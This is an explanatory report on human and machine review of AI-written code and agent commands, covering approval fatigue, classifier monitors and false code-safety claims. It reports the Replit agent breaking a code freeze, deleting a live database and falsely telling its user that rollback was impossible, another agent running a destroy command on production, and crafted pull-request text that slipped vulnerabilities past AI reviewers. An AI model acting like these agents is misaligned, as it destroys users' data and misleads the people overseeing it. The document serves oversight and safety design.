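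Human review has never caught every problem. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, unaided developers reported only half of the planted problems. Review also delays changes, and a correct security fix protects nobody while it waits for approval. Good tests, canary releases and quick rollback can also limit the harm from a bad change. The company may have removed reviews that had rarely found anything, while its reviewers kept commenting where they had something to say.

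Agarwal and colleagues collected practitioners' arguments about code review. Some practitioners argue that companies could leave review entirely to AI reviewers or have the agent check its own work. They could fairly ask anyone who wants to keep human approval to show what it catches. No one can show this from the company's data, because the study has no count of the defects that human reviewers stopped.

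### Harms that reverts and fixes would miss

The revert share is a limited measure of quality because it can fall while the number of reverts rises. At the usage levels of April 2026, reverts per developer had grown to an estimated 1.4 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. On-call engineers have to deal with every faulty release, so the number of reverts matters more to them than the share.

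The study counts a later fix only if the same author opened it in the same repository within 7 or 14 days. Suppose a change to the web shop's price service makes it charge out-of-date prices on a few products. An accountant notices six weeks later, and another team corrects the billing code. The study would count the original change as needing no fix.

That test also compares AI-authored pull requests with others from the same period, and both kinds went through the same thinner review. If it let more defects through in all the code, both groups would need more fixes and the difference between them could stay at zero. The test can show that AI-authored code is worse than the rest, but it isn't designed to show whether the company's code as a whole got worse when human review declined.

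Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 2.1 times for new features. AI may have given developers time to repair old faults, or they may have been repairing faults in new AI-written code. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no data from the company's bug tracker.

They had no incident records either. An engineer can often end an incident by changing a setting or adding servers, without reverting any code. For people who run live services, a count of the incidents each change caused would therefore be much more useful than a revert rate.

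Other problems may take longer to appear than the study lasted. The jsonschema patch described earlier printed the right text, so it would have needed no fix until someone changed the function that handles warnings. Reviewers also learn how a system works by reading changes to it. If only an agent has read a piece of code, the on-call engineer has no colleague to ask when it fails. Agarwal and colleagues found practitioners warning about this loss of understanding, although their sources are blog posts and forum threads, which don't show how often it happens.

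He and colleagues therefore claim only that they found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality. That is a fair reading, and it still counts against the prediction that less human review would quickly cause many visible failures.

### What machine reviewers add

An AI reviewer can read every pull request and comment within seconds. It can catch a missing test or an unhandled error before a person opens the change. Some practitioners already use one for such checks so that people can concentrate on design and risk. AI review covered about 84% of the company's pull requests, a share its human reviewers could hardly have matched at the new volume.

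Coverage doesn't show how many defects the AI reviewers found, and the study didn't measure that. Their value also depends on whether they make different mistakes from the code's author. In the price-service example, an agent might write both the code and its tests as if prices changed only overnight. A second model with similar training and access only to the same repository may not flag this error, but a maintainer who remembers that the sales team changes prices at noon would recognise it. The study didn't test how often author and reviewer miss the same errors.

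Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested a related weakness, which is how language models treat claims that code is safe. They asked models to look for security flaws in C and C++ functions. Each function came in two versions, one with a real flaw and one after the developers had fixed it. Along with the code, the models received notes in the style of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some of the notes were false in one of two ways:

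- **A false assurance** told the model that a missing safety check existed. For example, a note might state that line 12 makes sure a number isn't negative, when line 12 only returns an error code.
- **A false alarm** told the model that a safety check was missing from the fixed version, although it was there.

A model could disprove either claim by reading the function. The researchers compared the results with those from true notes about the same operations, so that the presence of a note couldn't explain the difference.

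False assurances misled the models much more than false alarms did. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. False assurances significantly reduced detection in four of seven other models tested later, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations, and they raised the share of fixed functions that deepseek-chat judged correctly from 67% to 79%. A false alarm about a missing check seems to prompt the model to look for the check and find it, while an assurance makes it less likely to look.

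This closely resembles an error of commission by a person using an automated aid. It doesn't seem to come mainly from an inability to read the code. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat in a separate request to check each claim, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Giving the model the results of such a check before it judged the function raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% on functions it hadn't seen before. For a second model, qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance.

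Telling the model to be careful was less dependable. When the assurances were reworded as claims to verify, detection improved by 18 points on the functions used to choose that wording. On new functions, the gain was less than half as large and could have been chance. A team that tries several prompts and keeps the best one can easily overestimate how much it helps in the same way.

The effect also varied by model. Kimi K2.6 flagged nearly every function whatever the notes claimed, so neither kind of false note changed its results much. Developers would soon ignore warnings from such a reviewer, so this resistance isn't a strength. Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves, showed the models single functions without the surrounding program, and tested no models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Their study had no human participants, so it doesn't show that an engineer would be harder to mislead.

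Pull requests often include claims that the code is safe. The description may state that the code validates every input, or a comment may state that a calling function has already checked for errors. Liu and Gao cite work by Alexopoulos and colleagues, who wrote misleading pull request details and refined them until production review systems missed 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities. They also cite Thornton, who tested leading models on 100 samples and found no significant effect from misleading code comments. The danger therefore depends on the model and on how well someone has crafted the claim. A team can still have a separate step check the safety claims in a pull request before a reviewing model relies on them.

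### Who bears the cost

The company's target counted the author's output but not the reviewer's work. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 239 practitioners described the same imbalance. Rahman and colleagues surveyed the same number of people from the same range of countries, and the two papers share authors, so both probably report on the same people and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Of the respondents, 77.8% said that they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common, and 57.7% described the increase as moderate or significant. One complained about AI use that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". The researchers call the extra work "reviewability debt". It arises when a pull request looks finished but its author hasn't explained its purpose, tested it properly or said who will maintain it. The reviewer has to fill these gaps before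 judging the code.

An agent can reorganise code across 40 files in minutes. The change is supposed to leave the program's behaviour exactly as it was, but even if the tests pass, the reviewer must look for differences that no test covers. If tests had passed, 52.3% of respondents would probably accept such a change from a person without further explanation, compared with 19.7% if it came from AI. This was the largest drop among eight kinds of change. For security-sensitive code, few would accept a change without explanation from either a person (8.4%) or AI (5.4%).

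The drop probably overstates the effect of AI authorship. The question about AI always came second, and only that question mentioned additional human explanation, which may have prompted people to want it. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour. The company's reviewers commented slightly more on AI-authored code, but they also gave many more approvals without comment as volume rose. Reviewers can want more evidence and still approve without asking for it when their queue is long.

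AI-authored changes vary in how much effort they take to review. About a quarter of those who gave usable answers about communication described little difference, or even easier reviews, when a colleague they trusted had checked the code and could explain it. This means the author must spend some of the time the tool saved on checking and understanding the code. The later discussion of review process design covers how to allocate reviewers' time.

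In 27.7% of the usable answers, reviewers described reviews of AI-authored code as more direct and checklist-like, with less teaching. One reason is that reviewers can't be sure whether the author will learn from a careful explanation or just paste it into the agent. But many newcomers learn a codebase from these explanations.

The number of pull requests per developer that received written human comments hardly changed, although they made up a much smaller share of each developer's output. A developer who opened 21 pull requests a month, with comments on 39% of them, received comments on about eight. At the end, with 44 pull requests and a rate of 21%, she received comments on about nine. The comments may have become shorter or less instructive, but the company's figures don't measure that.

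### Learning with and without an assistant

Companies that need more reviewers must train them or hire people trained elsewhere. Bainbridge worried that operators of automated plants would lose skills they no longer practised. Engineers who use AI assistants may never acquire some skills at all. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised trial with 52 programmers. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in a fellowship there.

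Participants had used Python at least weekly for over a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that printed a message every second while other functions ran. The other was to retrieve records and handle the error when one was missing. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The other half worked without AI. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible.

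Afterwards, all participants took a quiz on Trio without AI. Its 14 questions tested whether they could find errors, read code and explain the concepts they had just used. The quiz left out code writing, which the researchers considered less important for supervising AI.

The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The two groups' scores overlapped considerably. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant without the assistant would outscore one with it about 70% of the time.

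The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. The assistant did help people finish, since everyone who had it completed the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

The largest gap was on the debugging questions, which are closest to what a reviewer does. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them alone. Shen and Tamkin think this is why that group learned more. That is plausible, but the trial didn't vary how many errors people ran into.

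Scores also differed greatly with how people used the assistant. The researchers watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns:

| Use of the assistant | Participants | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
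| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. The table therefore can't show that a company would raise its engineers' scores by telling them to ask more questions, but it does show that access to an assistant didn't prevent people from learning.

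Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for seven years or more, although Anthropic calls the group "mostly junior". At every level of experience, the average score was higher without AI. Experienced engineers also have to learn new tools, and apparently they can miss the same lessons as beginners when they use AI. The trial didn't test whether they lost skills they already had.

A 35-minute task is weak evidence about years of practice. The quiz came within minutes, so it measured what people had just taken in rather than what they would remember a month later. Someone who used the assistant might learn the same material the next time her program failed, or the gap could widen if she handed every later problem to the assistant too. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) recommends tests that people take without AI, after a delay, and with problems that require them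 to apply what they learned to something new. People took Shen and Tamkin's quiz without AI, but not after a delay.

The participants also had little reason to learn Trio, because they received a flat payment and would probably never use it again. An engineer who will be on call for her own code has a stronger reason to understand it. But today's agents do far more of the work than a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Shen and Tamkin expect this to worsen the loss of learning, but they didn't test it.

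The trial also did not test much of what makes an experienced reviewer valuable. No participant had to judge a pull request, and the quiz covered a well-documented public library rather than the unrecorded details of a particular system, which engineers learn over years of changing and repairing it. To find out whether engineers learn less when agents do that work, a study would have to follow them for years and test them on the systems they run.

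## Approval prompts for agents that run commands

A pull request can wait for review, but a coding agent that needs approval to run a command stops work until someone responds. Each prompt covers one small step in the middle of a task, and the next may come a minute later. According to Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, people approve nearly every prompt.

### What a prompt leaves out

In Claude Code's original default mode, the user must approve every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Reading and searching files requires no approval. The user sees the proposed command and can allow it, refuse it or turn off future prompts for commands of that kind.

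What a command does often depends on more than its text. Prisma, a maker of database tools, describes commands that change a database to match the structure recorded in the code. They are meant for test databases and can destroy customer records if run on the live one. The database's address is usually in a setting that the command doesn't show, so the approval prompt looks the same in both cases and the user has to know where the setting points.

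Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists causes of dangerous actions by agents, including mistaking a shared resource for a test one. In an example adapted from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to a colleague. A user who didn't remember the exact name of her own job could easily have approved the deletion.

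Telling the program not to ask again creates a standing rule. A rule for a code formatter permits one predictable action, but a rule for Python permits any Python program the agent writes. Suppose an engineer creates the Python rule on Monday so that the agent can run tests. On Thursday the agent writes a script that deletes old price records, and the rule lets it run without a prompt.

Such rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule for shell commands by June 2026. It adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules for Python and similar languages that allow nearly as much. It does not make clear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

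### Why people stop reading

Most commands an agent proposes are harmless, so reading them rarely changes the outcome. If one prompt in 500 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to check, an engineer spends about 83 minutes reading for every dangerous command she could catch. Approving without reading is faster and gives the same result 499 times out of 500. Anthropic calls the resulting inattention "approval fatigue".

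Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the August 2026 article; the earlier engineering post gave 93%. Almost all of the commands may have been safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users apparently do read some requests, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Plans come less often than permission prompts and describe a whole piece of work. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangers.

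To test whether people read approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

Anthropic also gave these commands to the classifier in auto mode, a second AI model that judges the agent's actions in place of the user. The published counts imply these results:

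| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier did far better than the testers in a direct comparison on the same task. It blocked 89% of the commands, and the testers caught six of the 116 it let through, so asking a person as well would have added very little.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce such a drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Testers who clicked quickly from the start may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers also worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. An engineer with access to her company's live database might read more carefully, although these testers knew they were being evaluated.

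Anthropic measured its own product and reported the results in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default on several plans from 14 August 2026. Its engineering post reported less favourable results for an earlier version, whose classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of these misses, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, "Clean up the PR" does not authorise an agent to overwrite a branch's history.

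The classifier also lacks context because it receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic withholds these so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. As a result, the classifier can't determine whether a job number came from a real search or the agent made it up. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

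### Trust or habituation

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. According to a summary in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approve every action about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. In Baum and Laux's terms, many move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

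Anthropic describes a "steady accumulation of trust". On this reading, experienced users have learned which work the agent does reliably and now watch the whole task rather than single commands. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* says they interrupt when something seems unusual. Someone who follows the work can also notice a mistake that no single approval prompt would reveal, such as an agent repairing a service that isn't broken.

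The same figures fit habituation. Users may have tired of clicking and switched the prompts off, and may now miss commands they would once have at least glanced at. The rise in interruptions doesn't rule this out, because interrupting is the main way to stop an agent once approval is automatic. Users who approve each step have less need to interrupt, since they can refuse a bad step at the prompt.

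Two other explanations involve no change in anyone's judgement. Anthropic points out that the tool asked about each action by default, so some users may have been adjusting it to their preferences. The people with 750 sessions are also those who kept using Claude Code, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

Approval rates don't show how many dangerous actions a user catches. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. An attentive user stops 60 of the dangerous ones and a habituated user stops 10, while each also stops 99 harmless ones. Their approval rates are nearly the same, at 98.4% and 98.9%, but the attentive user lets 40 dangerous actions through and the habituated user lets 90 through.

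To distinguish justified trust from habituation, researchers would need to follow the same users from their first sessions and occasionally show them a simulated dangerous command, both when they approve each step and when they let the agent run. If users stopped a larger share of the simulated commands and fewer harmless actions as they gained experience, their trust would be justified. If they stopped fewer of both, habituation would be the better explanation. The researchers would also have to record when each user stepped in, since interrupting an agent after it deletes something doesn't undo the deletion. Anthropic's experiment doesn't answer this question because the testers only responded to prompts and were never asked to watch an agent running freely.

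### The Replit deletion

Approval prompts don't help if the agent never shows one. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports posts by Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, about using Replit, a service that builds and runs applications from descriptions in ordinary language. On 18 July 2025, he complained that Replit's agent was hiding bugs with invented data, and then that it had deleted his live database.

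Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The agent's instructions included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. According to SaaStr's own account, there were eleven warnings in capital letters. In screenshots described by Analytics India Magazine, the agent explained that it had found the database empty and assumed that a "push" would be safe. The command wiped the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

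The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back because it had destroyed every version. He tried anyway, and the rollback worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described rollback as covering database changes, but according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to that documentation. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent's claim.

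Many reports quoted the agent's statement that it had "panicked" and destroyed "months of work". This is poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model prompted to explain its actions produces a plausible account whether or not it is accurate. Lemkin had been building with Replit for only nine days, which casts doubt on the "months of work" claim.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", according to NDTV. He promised a refund and a postmortem. The company began giving each application separate development and production databases, improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation and started work on a mode that would let it plan but not change anything. Replit acknowledged in a blog post quoted by PulseAugur that, until then, a single database had held both test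 data and live customer data.

None of these accounts mentions an approval prompt for the command. Lemkin had asked the agent to get his permission, but nothing outside the agent enforced the request, so he had no chance to judge the command before it ran.

A prompt might not have saved the data either. SaaStr writes, "We never thought preview and dev databases would be … the same single database." If Lemkin had seen a request to push changes to a database he thought was for testing, he could reasonably have approved it. An experienced developer might have asked which database the command would reach, but the case can't show how many would have.

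The freeze still could not be enforced. On 20 July, Lemkin reported that the agent had broken it again within seconds of his post about the problem. SaaStr also doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases was the more useful change, because an agent that ignored a freeze would then damage only test data.

### A cleanup that reached production

On 26 February 2026, an agent deleted a live database belonging to Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club. Fortune (2026) covered the case, but Grigorev's own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, is the most detailed. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform keeps a state file listing the resources it manages, and Grigorev had left his on an old computer.

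Without the state file, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to create them again. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he expected five or six new resources, but the plan listed about a hundred. He stopped the run and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he fetched the old state file.

The agent unpacked the file into the working folder, and Grigorev didn't notice. Terraform's list now covered the live course platform. Some duplicates were hard to delete one by one, so the agent said it would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything on the list. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue. The command removed the network, the servers and the database, which held two and a half years of students' work. It also removed the automatic backups, which AWS deletes together with the database. AWS found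 a copy that customers can't see and restored it 24 hours later.

Claude Code showed no permission prompt because Grigorev had switched the prompts off. He did see the announcement, so unlike Lemkin he had a chance to intervene. Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and waits for confirmation, but his timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips the confirmation. As in the Kiro interruption, an agent with broad access chose deletion as the simplest repair.

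Grigorev teaches Terraform, so he had the knowledge to judge the command, but he did not know that the state file had changed. A prompt showing only `terraform destroy` would have looked the same with either file. A list of the resources to be destroyed, including the course database, would probably have stopped him, since he had spotted the mistake in the earlier plan from the number of resources alone.

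He blames himself, not Claude, which had advised him to keep the new project separate. He also says he would never have unpacked the production file into that folder and then run the command if he had been working by hand. That is plausible, but he is judging in hindsight.

### Limits that don't depend on attention

In both cases, the agent could reach the live database. Replit's current documentation describes a setup in which the agent can't change a live database. The database address setting points to the development database wherever the agent works, and the published application has its own value for that setting. The agent can view live data through a read-only copy. A mistaken push would then reach test data, even if the user had approved it without reading it.

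Replit still requires the user's approval for one step, which is applying changes in the database's structure to the live database when she publishes the application. It warns her about changes that could remove data and lets her try them on a copy first. This gives her far more information than the text of a command would. She can still make a mistake. If she fails to confirm that a column has been renamed, for instance, its data is lost.

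After the accident, Grigorev gave the new project its own Terraform setup, turned on deletion protection and began storing backups outside Terraform. Every night, an automated job builds a fresh database from the latest backup and runs a query to check that it works. He had never fully tested whether he could restore his data before the accident. He now reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself, a safeguard that depends on his attention.

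His new backups would survive another `terraform destroy`, but he kept everything in one AWS account, so an agent with full access to that account may still be able to delete them. He considered separate accounts excessive for a project he runs alone. For a system with more at stake, he recommends isolating the agent so that it can reach only the development environment.

Each limit also has a cost:

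- **Read-only access** also rules out repairs, the same drawback that narrower permissions had in the Kiro case.
- **Separate credentials** for test and production systems have to be set up and maintained. Anthropic makes a similar point about sandboxes, closed environments in which an agent can do little harm. Each new capability needs configuring, and work that requires network access breaks the isolation.
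- **Backups** restore only what existed when somebody made them. Grigorev's database made its nightly copy at 2 a.m. and disappeared at about 11 p.m., so that copy would have lacked some 21 hours of students' work. Nor can a backup recall confidential data that an agent has already published.

An engineer who lets an agent change production still has to judge some commands herself. If the agent does the rest of its work where it can't damage live data, she can let it run there without prompts, and the requests that reach her will be few enough to read.

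## Designing review for code and operational decisions

When an agent works where it can't damage live data, people have fewer decisions to make. The remaining decisions concern code about to reach customers and repairs to a running service. Engineers who can judge these have limited time, so designing a review process mostly means deciding how they should spend it.

### Sorting by reversibility and blast radius

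Two properties of a change indicate how much review it needs. One is reversibility, meaning how quickly and completely the team can undo it, and the other is its blast radius. Changes at the web shop might sort like this:

| | Small blast radius | Large blast radius |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | New wording on a help page | New checkout code that a setting can switch off |
| Hard to undo | Deleting one customer's old orders | Removing a column from the live orders database |

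The database change deserves the longest review, by someone who knows the orders system well. The help page may need only automated tests and a quick look. Releasing the checkout code gradually protects most customers if the code is bad. Gradual release can't help a customer whose orders have been deleted, so the deletion needs a backup and a second look beforehand.

Teams should judge whether a change is reversible by its effects as well as its code. Rolling back a shop's price service restores the old version within minutes, but by then the shop may have charged hundreds of people the wrong amount, and refunding them takes much longer.

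The length of a change is a poor guide to its risk, since the one-line edit that scheduled a nightly restart could have taken down delivery estimates. The author's rank is also a poor guide, which is one weakness of the sign-off rule that Amazon reportedly considered.

Fixed rules can handle most of the initial sorting of changes by risk. For instance, any change to database structure, permissions, payments or deployment settings could automatically count as high-risk. Anyone should be able to move a change into the high-risk group, but only an engineer responsible for the system should be able to move it out. The agent that wrote the change shouldn't make the final decision about its risk, because an agent that misunderstood the change will probably misjudge its risk too. Jarmak recommends that a person always authorise actions that are irreversible or have a large blast radius, however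 many routine successes the agent has had.

### Small changes, evidence and the right reviewer

A change with one purpose is easier to review than a change with several. If an agent reorganises the price service and adds the memory cache in the same pull request, the author should split it in two. The first should reorganise the service without changing its behaviour, and the second should add only the cache. Small changes also reach the main codebase sooner. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study at Microsoft in which work on long-lived branches took nearly nine extra days on average to reach the main codebase.

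Code can be split too finely for review. If ten fragments make sense only together, the reviewer has to reassemble them, and each one adds to the queue. It is therefore better to divide code by purpose than by a line limit.

According to Kamalı and colleagues, reviewers' main difficulty is understanding why a change exists and what it affects. The author can supply much of this. For the price cache, the pull request might include:

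- Intent: answer repeated price requests from memory. A changed price must appear in the shop within five seconds.
- Tests run: changed a price while the old one was in memory, and the new price appeared after three seconds (link to the test run). Nobody has tested memory use over a full day.
- Rollback plan: switch the cache off with its setting. No data needs restoring, but someone must refund any wrong charges.

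The admission about memory use may be the most useful line, because it points to the leak that later woke the on-call engineer. The link is also useful, because the reviewer can open the automated system's own record instead of trusting the agent's summary. Jarmak cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with an AI system's answers when checking them took less effort or the stakes were higher.

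The approval form can also require more than a tick. Jarmak suggests replacing "Have you reviewed this?" with a question about the particular risk, such as which access rule changed and which refused request shows that the rule still holds. For the price cache, the form could require the reviewer to say what happens when a price changes while the old one is in memory, and which test shows it. She could still get this wrong, but she would have to think about stale prices to answer.

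The reviewer should have worked on the affected system recently, which a senior title doesn't guarantee. She also needs the power to stop an action. Jarmak warns that naming a person who can't do so makes her accountable for something she doesn't control.

If only one engineer knows a system, she becomes a bottleneck, and reviews stop when she is on holiday. A less experienced colleague can read the same change separately and write down a verdict before seeing hers. This trains a replacement and adds a second opinion. Some old evidence supports separate reading. Kamalı and colleagues recount that in the era of formal inspections, when teams met to go through code together, Votta found that reviewers discovered most defects while preparing alone.

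### Dividing 100 hours of review

An example with invented numbers shows what sorting changes by risk can achieve. Suppose a company makes 400 changes a week and has 100 hours of reviewer time. Forty of the changes are high-risk. One in ten of these is faulty, and each fault that escapes review costs the company 50 units, where a unit could be a thousand euros. The other 360 changes are low-risk. One in twenty of these is faulty, and each escaped fault costs 1 unit. An average week therefore brings 4 high-risk faults and 18 low-risk ones.

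If reviewers spend 15 minutes on every change and catch 40% of the faults, 13.2 faults escape:

Loss = (4 × 0.6 × 50) + (18 × 0.6 × 1) = 120 + 10.8 = 130.8

Now suppose they give half their hours to the high-risk changes. Each of those gets 75 minutes, and the low-risk changes get a little over 8 minutes each. The reviewers catch 70% of the high-risk faults and 30% of the others:

Loss = (4 × 0.3 × 50) + (18 × 0.7 × 1) = 60 + 12.6 = 72.6

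The loss falls by 44%, although slightly more faults escape (13.8 instead of 13.2). A company that counted only escaped faults would conclude that the new process was worse.

The size of the saving depends on how much the longer reviews catch. If 75 minutes of reading caught only 45% of the high-risk faults, the loss would be 122.6, only slightly below 130.8. The saving also depends on correct sorting. Suppose the rules mistake 10 of the 40 high-risk changes for low-risk ones, and 10 harmless changes get the long reviews instead. The table compares this with the other cases:

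| | High-risk faults escaped | Low-risk faults escaped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 4.0 | 18.0 | 218.0 |
| 15 minutes for every change | 2.4 | 10.8 | 130.8 |
| Half the hours for 40 changes, all sorted correctly | 1.2 | 12.6 | 72.6 |
| The same, with 10 high-risk changes missed | 1.6 | 12.4 | 92.4 |
| The same, with the 40 changes picked at random | 2.6 | 11.9 | 143.9 |

Giving long reviews to randomly chosen changes is worse than giving every change equal time, because it leaves most high-risk changes with eight minutes. To do better than equal time, the company has to give long reviews to at least 11 of the 40 high-risk changes.

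That threshold assumes the missed changes are no more faulty than the rest. They may well be more faulty, because an author who doesn't see the danger in a change has less reason to test it carefully. If the 10 missed changes contained two of the week's four high-risk faults, the loss would rise from 92.4 to 112.4.

A company can check its sorting by having an experienced engineer re-sort a sample of the changes classed as low-risk. With 10 mistakes among 360 changes, a random sample of 20 a week would include only about one mistake every two weeks. She would find mistakes sooner by checking the kinds of changes where she expects them, such as edits to settings.

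Jarmak reports some experimental support for concentrating people's attention, from a study by Kale and colleagues on detecting hidden misbehaviour by AI agents. Detection was about 15% better when people saw only the cases that an automated monitor had flagged than when they oversaw everything, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The experiment did not involve ordinary code review, and even a 1% rate can swamp a team, because a million harmless actions would produce 10,000 false alarms.

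### Releasing gradually and counting what escaped

A canary can reduce the loss further. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each high-risk change first reaches 5% of customers and that the canary exposes half of the faults the reviewers missed. If those faults cause only 5% of their usual loss, the high-risk loss falls from 60 to 31.5 and the total from 72.6 to 44.1.

However, some of the most dangerous changes can't go through a canary. A team can't easily remove a database column for 5% of customers when they all share one database. A canary could also miss the out-of-date prices. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on the faults that gradual release is unlikely to reveal.

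After the release, the team needs to record each fault that reached customers, what it cost, which change caused it and how the review process had classified that change. He et al. could not do this for the company that doubled its output because they had no incident records. The team has to keep the record open for months, since some faults are discovered late, and should include incidents that ended without a revert.

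These records can help identify what to repair in the review process. If a serious fault came from a change labelled low-risk, the rules for sorting changes by risk need attention. If a reviewer missed it during 75 minutes of careful reading, they may have lacked evidence or known too little about the system. Kamalı and colleagues propose a five-stage process that ends with a retrospective after each pull request, so that such lessons carry into later reviews. They present this as a vision and haven't tested it.

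### Permission to investigate and permission to act

During an incident, an agent is most useful when it can read widely, but it is most dangerous when it can change things, so read and write access need separate permissions. One account can let the agent read telemetry, code and recent changes at any time. A second account, which the agent gets only after approval, can let it carry out only the approved action.

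Read-only access can still cause harm. A heavy query can slow down a database that is already overloaded, and logs can contain customers' personal data. The read-only account needs limits on the size of queries and on where the agent may send what it finds.

An agent's permission to act should depend on the type of action. Jarmak points out that hundreds of successful restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace the passwords that services use to reach one another. A mistake in replacing them could lock out the engineers as well as the services. The team should therefore keep a separate record for each type of action and widen the agent's authority one type at a time.

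The record should include what reviewers changed. Jarmak describes a reviewer who approves every database query after correcting its time window or target. Her approval rate is 100%, but the agent would repeat the same mistakes if it ran alone. A rate based on few cases is also less certain. If reviewers approved 9 of 10 proposals unchanged, the true rate could plausibly be from 60% to 98%. If they approved 90 of 100, it could plausibly be from 83% to 94%.

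In the memory incident, a useful request for approval might read: "Restart copy 3 of 12 of the price service. Memory is at 96% and has risen steadily since yesterday's release. The restart will help for about nine hours. The alternative is to roll back the release. This request expires in ten minutes." The engineer can see that a restart is only a temporary fix and that she could roll back the release instead. The time limit matters because the system keeps changing. An approval given at 3:00 may authorise the wrong action at 3:30 if a colleague has rolled back the release in the meantime.

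The team must also decide what the agent may do while it waits for approval. If it continues with steps that depend on the restart, a refusal may come too late, but stopping all work would delay harmless actions too. Pausing only the related actions is usually better.

Some emergencies leave no time for normal approval. For these, Jarmak recommends an explicit bypass that records who used it, why, what it covered and what has to happen afterwards. The normal approval step also needs testing. An engineer can deliberately reject a harmless proposed action and check that nothing runs. This test would have exposed the fault in Jarmak's own approval queue.

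### Where developers want to keep sign-off

*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, July 2026) reports on 448 Microsoft developers who described in their own words where they did and didn't want AI. The researchers sorted 1,535 answers by the greatest autonomy each allowed. In 74% of the answers, AI could at most do work that takes effect only after the developer approves it. Another 10% allowed AI to go ahead unless a person stopped it, and 16% allowed it to work with hardly any human involvement.

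For coding, testing and infrastructure, developers typically said AI could do the work if a person approved the result. For design and planning, and for work such as mentoring and communication, they typically said it should only make suggestions. They were more willing to hand over testing and security scans than coding, but many still wanted the final decision on code review. One explained that "marking my approval puts my name on it".

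Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work. Those who found a task more demanding were more willing to give up the required approval. The second effect was modest, but it matters for a team with a long queue, because the pressure to drop sign-off may be greatest where careful judgement is hardest. Years of experience in software had no detectable effect on the limits developers set on AI, while experience with AI tools made them more permissive.

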